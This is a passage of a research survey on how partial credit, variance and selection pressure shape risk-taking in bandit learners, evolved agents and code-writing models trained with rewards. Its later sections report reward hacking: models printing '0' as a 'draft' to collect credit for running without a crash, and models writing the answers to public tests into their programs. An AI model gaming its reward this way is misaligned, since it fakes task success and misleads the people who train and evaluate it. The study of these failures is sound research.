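Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The safe one always gives 1 point. The risky one gives 0 or 2.2 with equal odds, so it averages 1.1. An agent that tries each machine once and then sticks with the one that scored higher will abandon the risky machine half the time. Its estimate of the risky machine then stays at 0 because it never plays that machine again. Raising the larger prize from 2.2 to 10 would not help, because half of these agents would still get 0 on their only try.

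The lucky half overestimate the risky arm, but they keep playing it, which corrects their estimate and also exposes them to bad runs. If they leave for good as soon as their running average drops below 1, more than 85% of all agents end up on the safe arm. Agents that leave with too low an estimate can't correct it, because they no longer play the risky arm.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) proves a more general version of the effect, in which a bad impression makes the agent sample an option less often but not necessarily abandon it. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, found the same bias in ε-greedy, a common algorithm that plays the arm with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. Given a safe arm that always pays 0 and a risky arm that pays 1 or −1 with equal odds, the algorithm chooses the safe arm with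 a probability approaching 1 as exploration fades, even though it has no built-in penalty for variance. While the risky arm's average is above 0, the algorithm plays it often and the average keeps moving. Once the average falls below 0, it changes only on the rare exploratory plays, so it stays below 0 most of the time.

That result is for arms with equal average payoffs. When Haupt and Narayanan gave the risky arm a higher average, with payoffs spread evenly between −1 and 1.2, the algorithm still favored the safe arm for a long time before the guarantee of finding the better arm took effect.

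How strong the bias is depends on how the agent learns. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, studied a safe arm that pays 1 and a risky arm that averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Their learners have a learning rate α, which is the weight of the latest result, and a parameter β for how strongly their choices follow their estimates. In the long run they prefer the safe arm when

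α(β + 1) > 2

A learner that gives the latest result half the weight crosses this line at β = 3, where it chooses an arm that looks 1 point better about 20 times as often as the other. With a weight of one fifth, it crosses at β = 9, where the odds are about 8,000 to 1. Agents that learn slowly or explore often are therefore less prone to the error. Denrell and March reach the same conclusion but point out that such agents also stay longer with options that really are poor.

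Haupt and Narayanan removed the bias in two ways. The first adds a bonus to the estimate of any arm that the algorithm has rarely played. With a large enough bonus, the algorithm chose arms with equal averages equally often. The second gives more weight to results from arms that the algorithm was unlikely to choose, but this stopped working when they added a third, clearly worse arm.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maze in which optimism also helped. A short path gave more reward but carried a small chance of a cost far above the safety limit, and a long path had a fixed cost within the limit. The designers wanted the agent to take the long path. A risk-averse agent explored too cautiously to find it and got stuck, taking neither path, while an agent that explored optimistically learned to take the long one.

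Even partial credit far below the break-even amount can cause the hot stove effect. Suppose jumps land nine times in ten and walking earns 0.01. An agent that tries each once and follows the better result gives up jumping if its only jump misses, which happens one time in ten. The miss would tie with the walk if walking earned nothing or if missed jumps also earned 0.01. The effect can also occur without partial credit if the safe option has value of its own, as the safe arm does here. Denrell and March find the same bias in competitive selection, and evolved foraging bees show comparable caution in experiments.

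### A partner who is still learning

When agents work in a team, an action's score depends on what the others do. Early in training the others act roughly at random, so an action that scores well only when they choose the right actions gets a low average score. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game to show how this misleads learners. Two agents each choose one of three actions without communicating, and both receive the same score. The last column of the table gives the first agent's average score if its partner chooses at random.

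| First agent's action | Partner plays b0 | Partner plays b1 | Partner plays b2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |

The agents get the highest score, 11, when they play a0 and b0. But against a random partner, a0 averages −6.33, while a2 averages 3.67 because it never loses points. If the partner divides its other choices equally between b1 and b2, a0 is the first agent's best choice only when the partner plays b0 more than about 65% of the time. The partner has the same problem with b0, so neither agent gives the other a reason to change.

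In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, the agents first settled on a2 and b2, which scores 5. One agent then found that b1 scores 6 against a2 and switched. The other then found that a1 scores 7 against b1 and switched too, and they stayed there. An agent that then tries its part of the best combination alone gets −30 instead of 7. Agents that observed each other's actions and learned the value of every combination generally did not do much better, because they still chose actions by their average score against the partner's past behaviour.

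A second game by Claus and Boutilier isolates the effect of the penalty. Two combinations of actions score 10, a safe one scores 2, and the agents incur a penalty if each aims for a different 10-point combination. All other combinations score 0. Against a random partner, the safe action averages 2/3, and an action that could earn 10 averages (10 − penalty)/3. The safe action therefore averages more once the penalty exceeds 8. In the simulations, the agents reached a 10-point combination less often as the penalty grew.

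The same difficulty arises in cooperative coevolution, where each team member comes from its own evolving population and its fitness depends on the teammates it happens to get. *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Colby and Tumer, 2012) explains that this favours agents that do adequately with many partners over agents that would do best with the right ones.

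One remedy is leniency, which means judging an action by its better outcomes and ignoring some of the worse ones. In the version Colby and Tumer used, each agent works with several sets of teammates and keeps only its highest score. The next table applies this rule to the climbing game, with partners who choose at random.

| Number of partners tried | Expected best score for a0 | For a1 | For a2 |
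|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 6.63 | 3.81 | 5.52 |

With three partners, a0 comes out ahead because a random partner plays b0 a third of the time. If the right response were one in a thousand, three partners would almost never include it. Rockefeller, Khadka and Tumer (2020), in *Multi-level Fitness Critics for Cooperative Coevolution*, make this objection to leniency and other methods that rely on repeated evaluation, which they say need many samples and are inefficient when good combinations are hard to find.

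Leniency also depends on bad outcomes coming from partners who will improve. Suppose a0 scored 11, −30 or 0 with equal chance, whatever the partner did. Its best score in three tries would still average 6.63, so a lenient agent would keep choosing an action that loses more than 6 points on average. Colby and Tumer's algorithm therefore reduces the number of partner sets as evolution proceeds, so that agents are judged more by their average score once their partners have become competent.

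Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that chose actions by the best payoff each could possibly bring. In the game with two 10-point combinations, the two actions that could earn 10 points looked equally good, so the agents kept choosing mismatched ones and incurring the penalty. When the agents also considered how likely their partner was to play the matching action, they reached a 10-point combination every time.

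Partial credit makes the climbing game harder, but the penalties alone are enough to mislead the agents. If only the 11-point outcome counts as full success, the payoffs of 5, 6 and 7 are partial credit. Setting them to 0 and keeping the penalties leaves a2 ahead of a0 by 6.33 points on average, compared with 10 points in the original game. Setting the penalties to 0 and keeping the partial credit ties the two actions at an average of 3.67, so any reduction in the payoffs for a2 would put a0 ahead.

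## What have experiments with evolved agents found?

Evolved agents can become cautious even without partial credit or a search failure, because some forms of selection favour options whose scores vary little. Other forms favour risky options, even ones with a lower average score.

### Selection against variance

In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013) evolved agents that each made a single bet in their lives. Each agent inherited a number χ between 0 and 1, and won 1/χ points with probability χ and nothing otherwise. An agent with χ = 0.5 won 2 points half the time, and an agent with χ = 1 always got 1 point. Every bet yielded 1 point on average, so a difference in average score cannot explain any preference that evolved.

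Agents left offspring in proportion to their points, and 1% of the offspring mutated to a new random χ. If selected favored neither safer nor riskier bets, χ would drift and average 0.5 across runs. In 1,000 runs with 100 agents each, it averaged 0.69 after 950 generations, which indicates a preference for safer bets. Populations of 50 also evolved a clear preference for safer bets, while populations of 5,000 and 10,000 showed little or none. Hintze and colleagues put the limit for this effect at about 1,000 agents.

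The preference arises because the agents compete for a fixed number of places in the next generation. Suppose one agent bets at even odds on 2 points or nothing while 99 others take a guaranteed 1 point. If the gambler wins, it has 2 of 101 points, because its win also raises the total. On average it gets 1/101 of the places, about 1% less than the 1/100 it would get by playing safe. In a population of two, the gambler gets either two thirds of the places or none, which averages one third instead of a half.

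The biologist John Gillespie approximated this effect as

effective fitness = mean − variance / N

where N is the population size. The variance of a bet is 1/χ − 1, so the bet on 2 points or nothing has a variance of 1. It costs an agent about 1% of its fitness in a population of 100 and about 0.01% in a population of 10,000. Hintze and colleagues checked the formula by putting one perfectly safe agent into a population of 50 with a riskier strategy and counting how often its descendants took over. The formula got the direction right, but they had to halve its estimate to match the simulations.

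Splitting a large population into groups of no more than about 150 agents restored the preference for safer bets. With 16,384 agents in 128 groups of 128, this preference evolved at every migration rate tested, even when half of each group moved every generation. Agents competed only within their own group, so the size of the group mattered instead of the size of the whole population.

The preference for caution also depended on the bet being rare and important. It faded as the researchers increased the fixed number of points they added to every agent's score. It faded too when agents made the same bet several times in their lives, although small populations still evolved some caution when agents made ten bets.

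In most evolutionary runs, selection against variance will have a much smaller effect than partial credit. If 100 agents get one attempt each at the platform game and leave offspring in proportion to their scores, it lowers the break-even credit from 0.3 to about 0.293. It can therefore decide between options with nearly equal average scores, but it would not explain why a population walks to the foot of the platform when jumping scores 10% more on average.

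### Luck that a whole generation shares

In Hintze and colleagues' gamble, each agent had its own luck. Variance matters much more when a single event decides the outcome for everyone.

Suppose agents with a risky strategy leave 2 copies each in a wet year and 0.4 in a dry one, and that wet and dry years are equally likely. They average 1.2 copies a year. If each agent's weather were independent, a large population of these agents would grow by about 20% a year. If they all share the weather, a wet year and a dry year together multiply the population by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it shrinks. Its long-run growth then depends on the geometric mean, which is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89 per year. A larger population does not help, because a dry year affects every member. A strategy that leaves 1 copy every year will outlast the risky one.

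Investors call the rule of maximising the geometric mean the Kelly criterion. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* argues that the rule has a stronger justification in biology than in finance. It suits only investors with a logarithmic utility function, whereas a population grows by multiplication whatever its members prefer.

When an evolutionary algorithm tests a whole generation in the same randomly drawn environment, such as one new maze per generation, all copies of a strategy share the same luck. If each agent gets its own randomly drawn maze, luck differs between agents and averages out across a strategy's copies.

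The selection model in *Alignment by Socialization*, which extends one that Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published in 2011, can represent both kinds of luck. In the earlier example, taking on the task is the right choice 80% of the time, and 80% of members should take it on. That example assumes that all agents share the outcome and that those that choose wrongly leave no copies. A member of that population chooses correctly only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for an agent that always takes on the task. But if every member always took on the task, the population would die out the first time refusing was the right choice, which happens after five generations on average.

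The best mixture changes when agents share the outcome in only some generations and each draw their own in the rest.

| Generations in which all agents share the outcome | Share of agents that should take on the task |
|---|---|
| All | 80% |
| Half | 88% |
| One in ten | 97% |
| None | 100% |

If agents share even a little of their luck, refusing some gambles is worthwhile, because the shared failures are the ones that can end the population. These figures are exact for a very simple model with an unlimited number of agents. In real populations, chance also affects which agents reproduce.

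Fluctuating environments can also favour risk-taking. *Navigating Uncertainty* (2024) calculates how likely a single mutant is to take over a population when the environment changes quickly. With some payoff probabilities, a mutant with a lower average and higher variance was more likely to take over than one with a higher average and lower variance. With the probabilities reversed, a lower variance could make up for a lower average. When the two probabilities were equal, only the average mattered.

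### Selection that favours gambling

Many evolutionary algorithms rank agents and let only the best reproduce. An agent that just misses the cut-off leaves no more offspring than one that fails badly, so selection can favour a strategy that occasionally does very well.

Suppose 100 agents get one trial each, and the top ten leave ten offspring each. A safe strategy always scores 0.5. A risky one scores 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages only 0.2. A single risky agent among 99 safe ones has a one in five chance of coming first and leaving ten copies. That is two copies on average, while the safe agents leave slightly less than one each. The number of risky agents roughly doubles each generation until they make up half the population. After that, enough of them usually score 1 to fill most or all of the top ten places.

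While risky agents are rare, selection favours them if their chance of beating the safe score is greater than the share of the population that reproduces. Here the chance is 20% and the share is 10%. If the top half reproduced instead, leaving two offspring each, a risky agent would leave 0.4 copies on average and its strategy would tend to die out. The cut-off for reproducing works like the pass mark in the rock-collecting example, except that it depends on the other agents' scores.

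Averaging each agent's score over more trials removes this advantage, because the risky agents' averages settle near 0.2. The next table returns to the case where the top tenth reproduce.

| Trials per agent | Chance that a risky agent averages above 0.5 | Average offspring of a rare risky agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 1.04 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.58 |
| 11 | 1.2% | 0.12 |

With three trials the two strategies are almost even, and with five the safe one is clearly ahead. More trials also weaken the selection against variance in Hintze and colleagues' gamble. But adding trials does not correct partial credit that is too generous, because such credit raises the safe option's average, and extra trials only make the estimate of that average more accurate.

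*Patterns of environmental variance across environments and traits in domestic cattle* notes that strong selection for a high value of a trait might also increase its variability in livestock, because more variable animals produce more of the extremes that breeders select. Similarly, economists have long conjectured that winner-take-all contests, such as patent races, let risk-takers survive and drive the risk-averse to extinction. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) examine this idea in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*.

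Simulations with other rules have produced risk-neutrality as well as risk-seeking. *Evolution of value-based decision-making preferences in the population* (2017) ran 10,000 simulations in which 15 strategies competed. In the setting with the strongest competition, a risk-neutral strategy came to dominate in 49.8% of simulations and a risk-seeking one in 48.2%. No risk-averse strategy came to dominate in that setting. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics*, found that the rules of reproduction, the population size and the number of decisions in a lifetime could each greatly affect which of two strategies won. A report that evolution favours caution therefore needs to describe the selection scheme.

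### The flies that stopped walking

Tehrani-Saleh, Olson and Adami (2016), in *Flies as Ship Captains?*, evolved agents that could earn points by moving but risked losing them in a collision. They asked whether the need to avoid collisions could by itself have produced a habit of real fruit flies, which stop walking when another fly's image moves from back to front across their eye and keep walking when it moves from front to back. If two flies are on crossing paths, the one that will reach the crossing second sees the other move from back to front. Ship captains use a similar rule to decide who gives way.

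Each simulated fly had twelve light sensors and a small network of logic gates that told it either to walk or to stop. It met 100 objects, one at a time, for 250 time steps each. Every step it walked earned 0.004 points, so walking through a whole encounter earned 1 point. A collision cost 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 points, depending on the experiment. The total score was the sum, over the 100 encounters, of

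reward for walking − penalty × collision

where "collision" is 1 if the fly hit the object and 0 if it did not. For each penalty, the researchers evolved 20 populations of 100 flies for 50,000 generations, with offspring roughly in proportion to score.

The researchers also made the visual cue perfectly reliable, so every object that moved from back to front would hit the fly if it kept walking. They calculated that if objects moved in random directions, only about 20% to 30% of those moving from back to front would hit the fly. When they tried random directions, the habit did not evolve.

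The habit evolved only with penalties of 2 and 3, and not in every population. The most successful fly at a penalty of 2 followed the rule in 97 of its 100 encounters. It stopped for only part of each dangerous encounter, so it avoided the collision and still earned some points for walking. Across all 20 populations at that penalty, flies on average scored about 20% lower than this one and followed the rule in about 20% fewer encounters. With a penalty of 1, flies mostly ignored collisions, stopping only in the most obvious cases. With penalties of 5 and 10, they stood still. Longer runs made no significant difference.

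The scoring formula helps explain the narrow range. A fly that never stops follows the rule in 50 of the 100 encounters, so about half were dangerous. This fly earns 1 point in each safe encounter and 1 point minus the penalty in each dangerous one. A fly that never walks scores 0. The third column below shows how many collisions a fly must avoid to score above 0 if it walks in every safe encounter and earns nothing when it stops.

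| Penalty | Score for always walking | Collisions a fly must avoid to beat standing still | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | None | Mostly ignoring collisions |
| 2 | 0 | More than 0% | Avoidance in some populations |
| 3 | −50 | More than 50% | Avoidance in some populations |
| 5 | −150 | More than 75% | Standing still |
| 10 | −400 | More than 89% | Standing still |

With a penalty of 1, a fly that ignores every collision scores well, and learning to avoid collisions adds only the points it can earn by walking during part of a dangerous encounter. With a penalty of 2, always walking scores the same as standing still, so a walking fly needs only a slight ability to avoid collisions to score higher. With a penalty of 10, a walking fly has to avoid about eight in nine collisions to outscore one that stands still.

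A fly that followed the rule perfectly would score at least 50 at every penalty. Standing still was therefore never the highest-scoring strategy, and the flies that stood still did so because evolution had failed to find a better one. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues likewise suggest that high penalties discouraged flies from walking, which kept evolution from exploring other strategies. The self-driving car that stays parked because it still drives badly has the same problem.

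This experiment varied a penalty for failure, not credit for near misses. Standing still earned 0 points at every setting, and no fly earned anything for almost avoiding a collision. The expected scores can still be converted to the scale used for partial credit. If a collision counts as 0 and a full walk without one counts as 1, standing still is worth 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9 at the five penalties. A larger penalty therefore changes the order of the strategies just as more credit for standing still would.

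Adding the same amount to every score keeps strategies in the same order but can change how strongly selection acts. When agents leave offspring in proportion to their scores, an agent with 2 points leaves twice as many as an agent with 1. If both scores rise by 10 points, the first agent leaves only 9% more than the second. Rewarding flies for standing still could therefore have given different results from penalizing them for collisions, even with the strategies in the same order. The values of 0.5 and 0.67 can't be used to judge how much partial credit is safe in another task.

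### Bees that learned too fast

Evolution can also produce caution by shaping how an agent learns during its life. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2001) evolved simulated bees that chose between blue and yellow flowers. The better colour changed between generations and again partway through each bee's life, so the bees could not inherit a colour preference that would always serve them. Instead, they evolved a rule for updating their expectations after each visit.

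A simulated bee's fitness was the average amount of nectar it collected over 100 flower visits, with no bonus for reliability. Flowers of one colour always held 0.7 microlitres of nectar, while a fifth of the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre and the rest were empty. In about half of the evolutionary runs, the bees learned to choose by reward. They strongly preferred the better colour and switched quickly when the two colours swapped rewards.

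The researchers then tested the evolved bees with two flower colours that were equally good on average. Every flower of one colour held half a microlitre of nectar, while half the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre and the rest were empty. The bees clearly preferred the constant colour. Real bumblebees had shown the same preference in an earlier experiment. They made 85% of their visits to flowers that always held 2 microlitres, when a third of the alternative flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest were empty.

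Biologists had usually explained this behaviour with a concave utility function for nectar, but the simulated bees had no such function. They had evolved learning rates of about 0.8, so one empty flower reduced their expectation for that colour almost to zero and triggered the hot stove effect. Niv and colleagues proved, under general conditions on how a bee chooses, that this kind of learner visits the variable flower less than half the time at any learning rate, and that its visits become less frequent as the rate increases. Their simulations showed the same pattern when they fixed the evolved bees' learning rates at different values.

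Bees that evolved with two constant colours, one richer than the other, also avoided variable flowers in later tests, so caution can evolve without a constant colour being better than a variable one. A high learning rate helps a bee respond quickly when the flowers change, but it also makes the bee cautious. A small wheeled robot with an evolved bee's controller behaved the same way when it searched an arena lined with coloured flowers.

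Unusually, the bees' caution in these experiments came from how each bee learns rather than from the score that evolution used. Selection acted on total nectar, so a reliable flower and a variable one with the same average counted equally. A designer who found the bees too cautious would therefore gain little by looking for partial credit in the fitness function.

### Agents that can run out of resources

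In many simulated worlds, an agent dies when its energy runs out. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) worked out how such a limit affects an agent that simply maximises its expected total reward. The agent starts with a budget that changes with every reward or loss, and the run ends when the budget reaches zero. The agent cannot lose more than it has, so with 10 points left, a loss of 100 removes only 10.

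Their example is an assistant whose budget is the user's patience. It can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extremely detailed one.

| Action | Possible changes in patience | Average | Average with 10 points left and one round to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

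With one round left and little patience remaining, the assistant should give the extremely detailed answer. Its worst outcome is five times as bad as the moderate answer's, but either would end the conversation, and the assistant would lose the same 10 points. If many rounds remain, the assistant would lose all the later rewards by ending the conversation, so it should ask for more detail and build up patience slowly. When there is plenty of patience, it can give the moderate answer, which has the highest average.

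Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that these three patterns hold more generally. Agents with large budgets choose the option with the highest average reward. Agents with small budgets play it safe if there is enough future reward to protect, and gamble if the end is near. The same agent can therefore be cautious early in a run and reckless later, even though its reward function stays the same.

This makes it hard for a larger penalty to discourage gambling. Raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 makes no difference to an agent that has only 10 points to lose. The paper instead proposes giving more points for an outcome that the dangerous action never produces, such as the neutral reaction to a request for more detail. With 10 points left and one round to go, this reaction would have to be worth more than 9 points instead of 1. If the designer always gave that many points, asking for more detail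 would also beat the moderate answer's average of 7, and the assistant would have little reason to answer anything. The paper therefore lets the bonus depend on the budget, so a designer can offer it only when the agent would otherwise gamble.

These results are for agents that know all the probabilities and plan perfectly, not for evolved agents. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) gives some related evidence from evolution. Its agents inherited weights that determined which things they found rewarding, and they needed energy from food to survive and reproduce. In one environment, agents lost 10 units of energy when they fell into a pitfall. Two of the seven populations that evolved there died out. In the other five, the weight for pitfalls became positive, so the agents came to approach pitfalls instead of avoiding them.

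Food near the pitfalls made this worthwhile, and an agent that foraged well could survive the loss of energy, but many agents died close to pitfalls. In separate simulations, most prey evolved a fear of predators. The paper suggests that pitfalls exert weaker selection than predators because they do not hunt, kill outright or multiply. This fits Jarne Ornia and colleagues' point that a loss matters most when it can end the run, although predators and pitfalls differ in too many ways to be sure that this is the cause.

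### Has anyone varied partial credit alone?

No published experiment appears to have varied only the credit for near misses while evolving agents that choose between a safe and a risky option. Lenski and colleagues come closest in their scoring, because they compared populations with and without rewards for simpler logic functions. But they did not test rewards large enough to make settling for the simpler functions score higher than pursuing a more complex one.

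*Sooner than Expected* (2016) describes agents evolved under several scoring rules. The agents had to switch between seeking high-quality and low-quality areas, and they could earn points for correct switches, for their positions over the whole run or for their final position. Each rule weighted these achievements differently. Because this changed what the agents earned points for, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of giving more or less credit for the same near miss.

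Designers have also noticed agents settling for easy points, but haven't tested how much those points mattered. *NeuroPAL* (2025) evolved agents to play the strategy game StarCraft, with points for constructing buildings, producing units and destroying enemy forces as well as for winning. It reports that agents tended to prefer immediate gains, such as the points for an early building, to strategies that need more preparation. To counter this, the score included up to 500 points for having more of the game's possible actions available. These points reward preparation directly, but they don't show whether giving fewer points for early gains would have worked as well.

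The falling-object task of Goldenberg and colleagues would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could evolve three sets of agents, one with the original straight-line score, one with the squared distance and one with a count of catches, keeping the network, trials and selection scheme the same. This would test whether only the squared distance makes agents wait between two possible landing points.

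## What happens when code-writing models are rewarded for passing some of the tests?

Researchers have trained the same code-writing model on the same problems with and without partial credit, a comparison that the experiments on evolved agents lack. Rewarding code merely for running without a crash did harm, while rewarding it for each test passed mostly made little difference. Some schemes that built on per-test credit did better than all-or-nothing scoring.

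In this kind of training, a model reads a programming problem and writes a program. A computer then runs the program on a set of tests, each pairing an input with its correct output. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, while the pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed. The goal is a program that passes every test, as in programming contests where a solution that fails one test scores zero.

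Researchers usually report success as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs written for the same problem passes every test. To estimate it, they let the model write n programs, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail. If 2 of 16 programs pass, pass@1 is 12.5%, pass@4 is 45% and pass@16 is 100%.

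Pass@1 is the average success rate, while pass@16 is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the others gets 50% on both measures. A model that solves each problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@16 is almost 100%.

### Credit for running without a crash

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (*Agnostics*, 2025) trained Qwen 3 4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to solve contest problems in the programming language Lua. Their usual reward was all-or-nothing. In two other runs, they also gave 0.2 to any program that finished without an error but printed a wrong answer. They measured how often each trained model's programs passed every test, on 105 held-out problems from the training source and on a separate benchmark.

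| Reward in training | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Separate benchmark, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 15.6% | 20.2% |

During training, the points from partial credit rose faster than those from full success. In the outputs the researchers inspected, the models often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0".

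The gap on the separate benchmark may be partly due to chance. Sixteen Lua models trained without partial credit, some of them with other settings, scored between 19.4% and 23.0% on that benchmark, and the table shows the best of the sixteen. Of the two runs with partial credit, one scored within that range and the other just below it. Both improved on the untrained model's 11%, so partial credit slowed learning but didn't stop it. The gap on the held-out problems is much larger, but the researchers report no repeated runs for that measure.

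The arithmetic of the break-even credit explains why printing "0" can pay. Suppose an honest attempt passes every test with probability p and crashes with probability x, where a crash includes a program that never starts or runs out of time. Otherwise it prints a wrong answer and earns 0.2. Its expected score is

p + 0.2(1 − p − x)

A program that prints "0" never crashes and, on almost any problem, never passes every test, so it always earns 0.2. It scores higher than the honest attempt when

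p < x/4

If 40% of honest attempts crash, more than 10% of them must succeed for honest attempts to score higher on average than printing "0". If honest attempts never crashed, they would earn at least 0.2 every time, and printing "0" could not score higher on average. As in the platform game, the problem arises because some failures earn more credit than others.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues do not report how often the Lua programs crashed. The untrained model solved 11% of the benchmark problems, so printing "0" would score higher on average than honest attempts if more than 44% of those attempts crashed. In OCaml, another language in the study, about 55% of the untrained model's programs contained syntax errors, and the model solved about 1% of the problems. At that crash rate, it would have to solve about 14% to match the average score from printing "0", so with the same credit, printing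 "0" would have scored much higher than honest attempts in OCaml.

These averages also hide differences between problems. On a problem that the model never solves, printing "0" scores higher on average than a real attempt if the attempt has any risk of crashing. Printing "0" on such problems doesn't reduce the number of problems the model solves at first, but the model then gets no practice on the ones it most needs to learn.

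A smaller credit would help less than the formula suggests. With a credit of 0.02 instead of 0.2, printing "0" would score higher only when p is below x/49. But when no attempt in a group succeeds, normalising the rewards within the group cancels out the size of the credit, so training would still favour programs that print "0" over ones that crash just as strongly.

*Agnostics* also tried giving credit for passing only the public tests, the examples shown in the problem statement, but the models learned to write those answers directly into their programs. It therefore kept the all-or-nothing reward, which worked even when a model rarely succeeded at first. In Fortran, only 0.09% of the untrained model's attempts at the training problems were correct, yet training raised its score on the separate benchmark from about 0 to 15%. The prompt included some advice on common Fortran mistakes to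 help it start. Two smaller models did not improve under the same method, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

Another way to reduce reward hacking is to keep the model in training from writing the code that triggers the credit. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a program earns partial credit by printing messages that show it has reached a stage such as loading its data. A separate copy of the language model inserts the print statements, because the model in training could otherwise print the messages without doing the work.

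### Credit for each test passed

A pass-rate reward is harder to earn without attempting the problem, since a program that prints "0" passes only the tests whose answer is 0. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the pass-rate reward with the all-or-nothing reward, keeping the other training settings the same. They trained three models on 3,521 Python problems and tested them on 403 others. Each run had 768 updates, and each update used 16 attempts at each of 64 problems.

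They trained all three models with GRPO and repeated the comparison for one of them with RLOO. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for the all-or-nothing reward and the second is for the pass-rate reward.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
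| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% / 40.9% | 57.6% / 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% / 40.8% | 58.8% / 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% / 44.2% | 59.1% / 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% / 22.8% | 30.5% / 28.8% |

Pass@1 was almost the same under both rewards except for Qwen3-4B, which did better with the all-or-nothing reward. Pass@16 was lower with the pass-rate reward in all four comparisons, but only by about 2 points. In the first comparison, the all-or-nothing run solved 231 of the 403 test problems at least once and the pass-rate run solved 224. Only one of the two runs solved 23 of the problems, the all-or-nothing run 15 and the pass-rate run 8. Tossing a coin 23 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

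The pass-rate reward sped up early learning with GRPO, but the run with the all-or-nothing reward caught up. The early lead was weaker with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the differences between partly correct programs while fully correct ones are still rare.

They also tried two modified rewards on the first model. One gave more weight to harder tests, after sorting each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard by how often three models, including this one, passed them. The model trained with it reached a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%, no better than with the plain pass rate as the reward. This reward imitated one that Xiaomi used for its MiMo model, but Xiaomi has not published all the details, so MiMo's version may behave differently.

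The other modification used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and the all-or-nothing reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout, so starting with the pass-rate reward had little lasting effect.

### Why the extra feedback did not help

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that a pass rate adds little information because a program tends to pass or fail all its tests together. They set aside the groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, because the model learns nothing from them. Of the remaining groups, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the attempts in them scored between 0 and 1.

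They then tested whether these intermediate scores move the model towards correct programs. Their gradient probe works as follows:

1. Take a model from early in a pass-rate run, and select problems on which none of its 16 attempts passed every test.
2. Have a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write a solution that does pass every test, and drop the problems for which it cannot. This left 392 problems.
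3. Record how probable the model in training finds that reference solution.
4. Make one small update from the 16 failed attempts, using their pass rates as rewards.
5. Measure how much more or less probable the reference solution has become.

The probability of the reference solution hardly changed. For comparison, the researchers added a reworded copy of it to each group as an extra attempt with a reward of 1. The update then made the reference solution clearly more probable under either reward.

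To find out why the failed attempts had so little combined effect, the researchers repeated the update with one attempt at a time on 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some attempts made the reference solution more probable and others made it less probable, so their effects largely cancelled out.

The probe is better at explaining why a pass-rate reward would only match an all-or-nothing reward than why it would do worse. On the same groups, an all-or-nothing reward gives every attempt 0 and produces no update, so a pass-rate update that achieves almost nothing is about as good. The probe also tracks only one reference solution, so it would miss progress towards a different correct program. The positive result with the added copy is unsurprising because that copy resembles the solution the probe tracks.

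One-step tests like this can also misjudge how much a reward helps. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, checked a gradient test against full training for rewards that score individual steps of a solution. The test ranked the rewards correctly but overestimated the benefit of each by one to two percentage points, as much as the gains it was meant to detect.

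### Wrong approaches that outscore fixable ones

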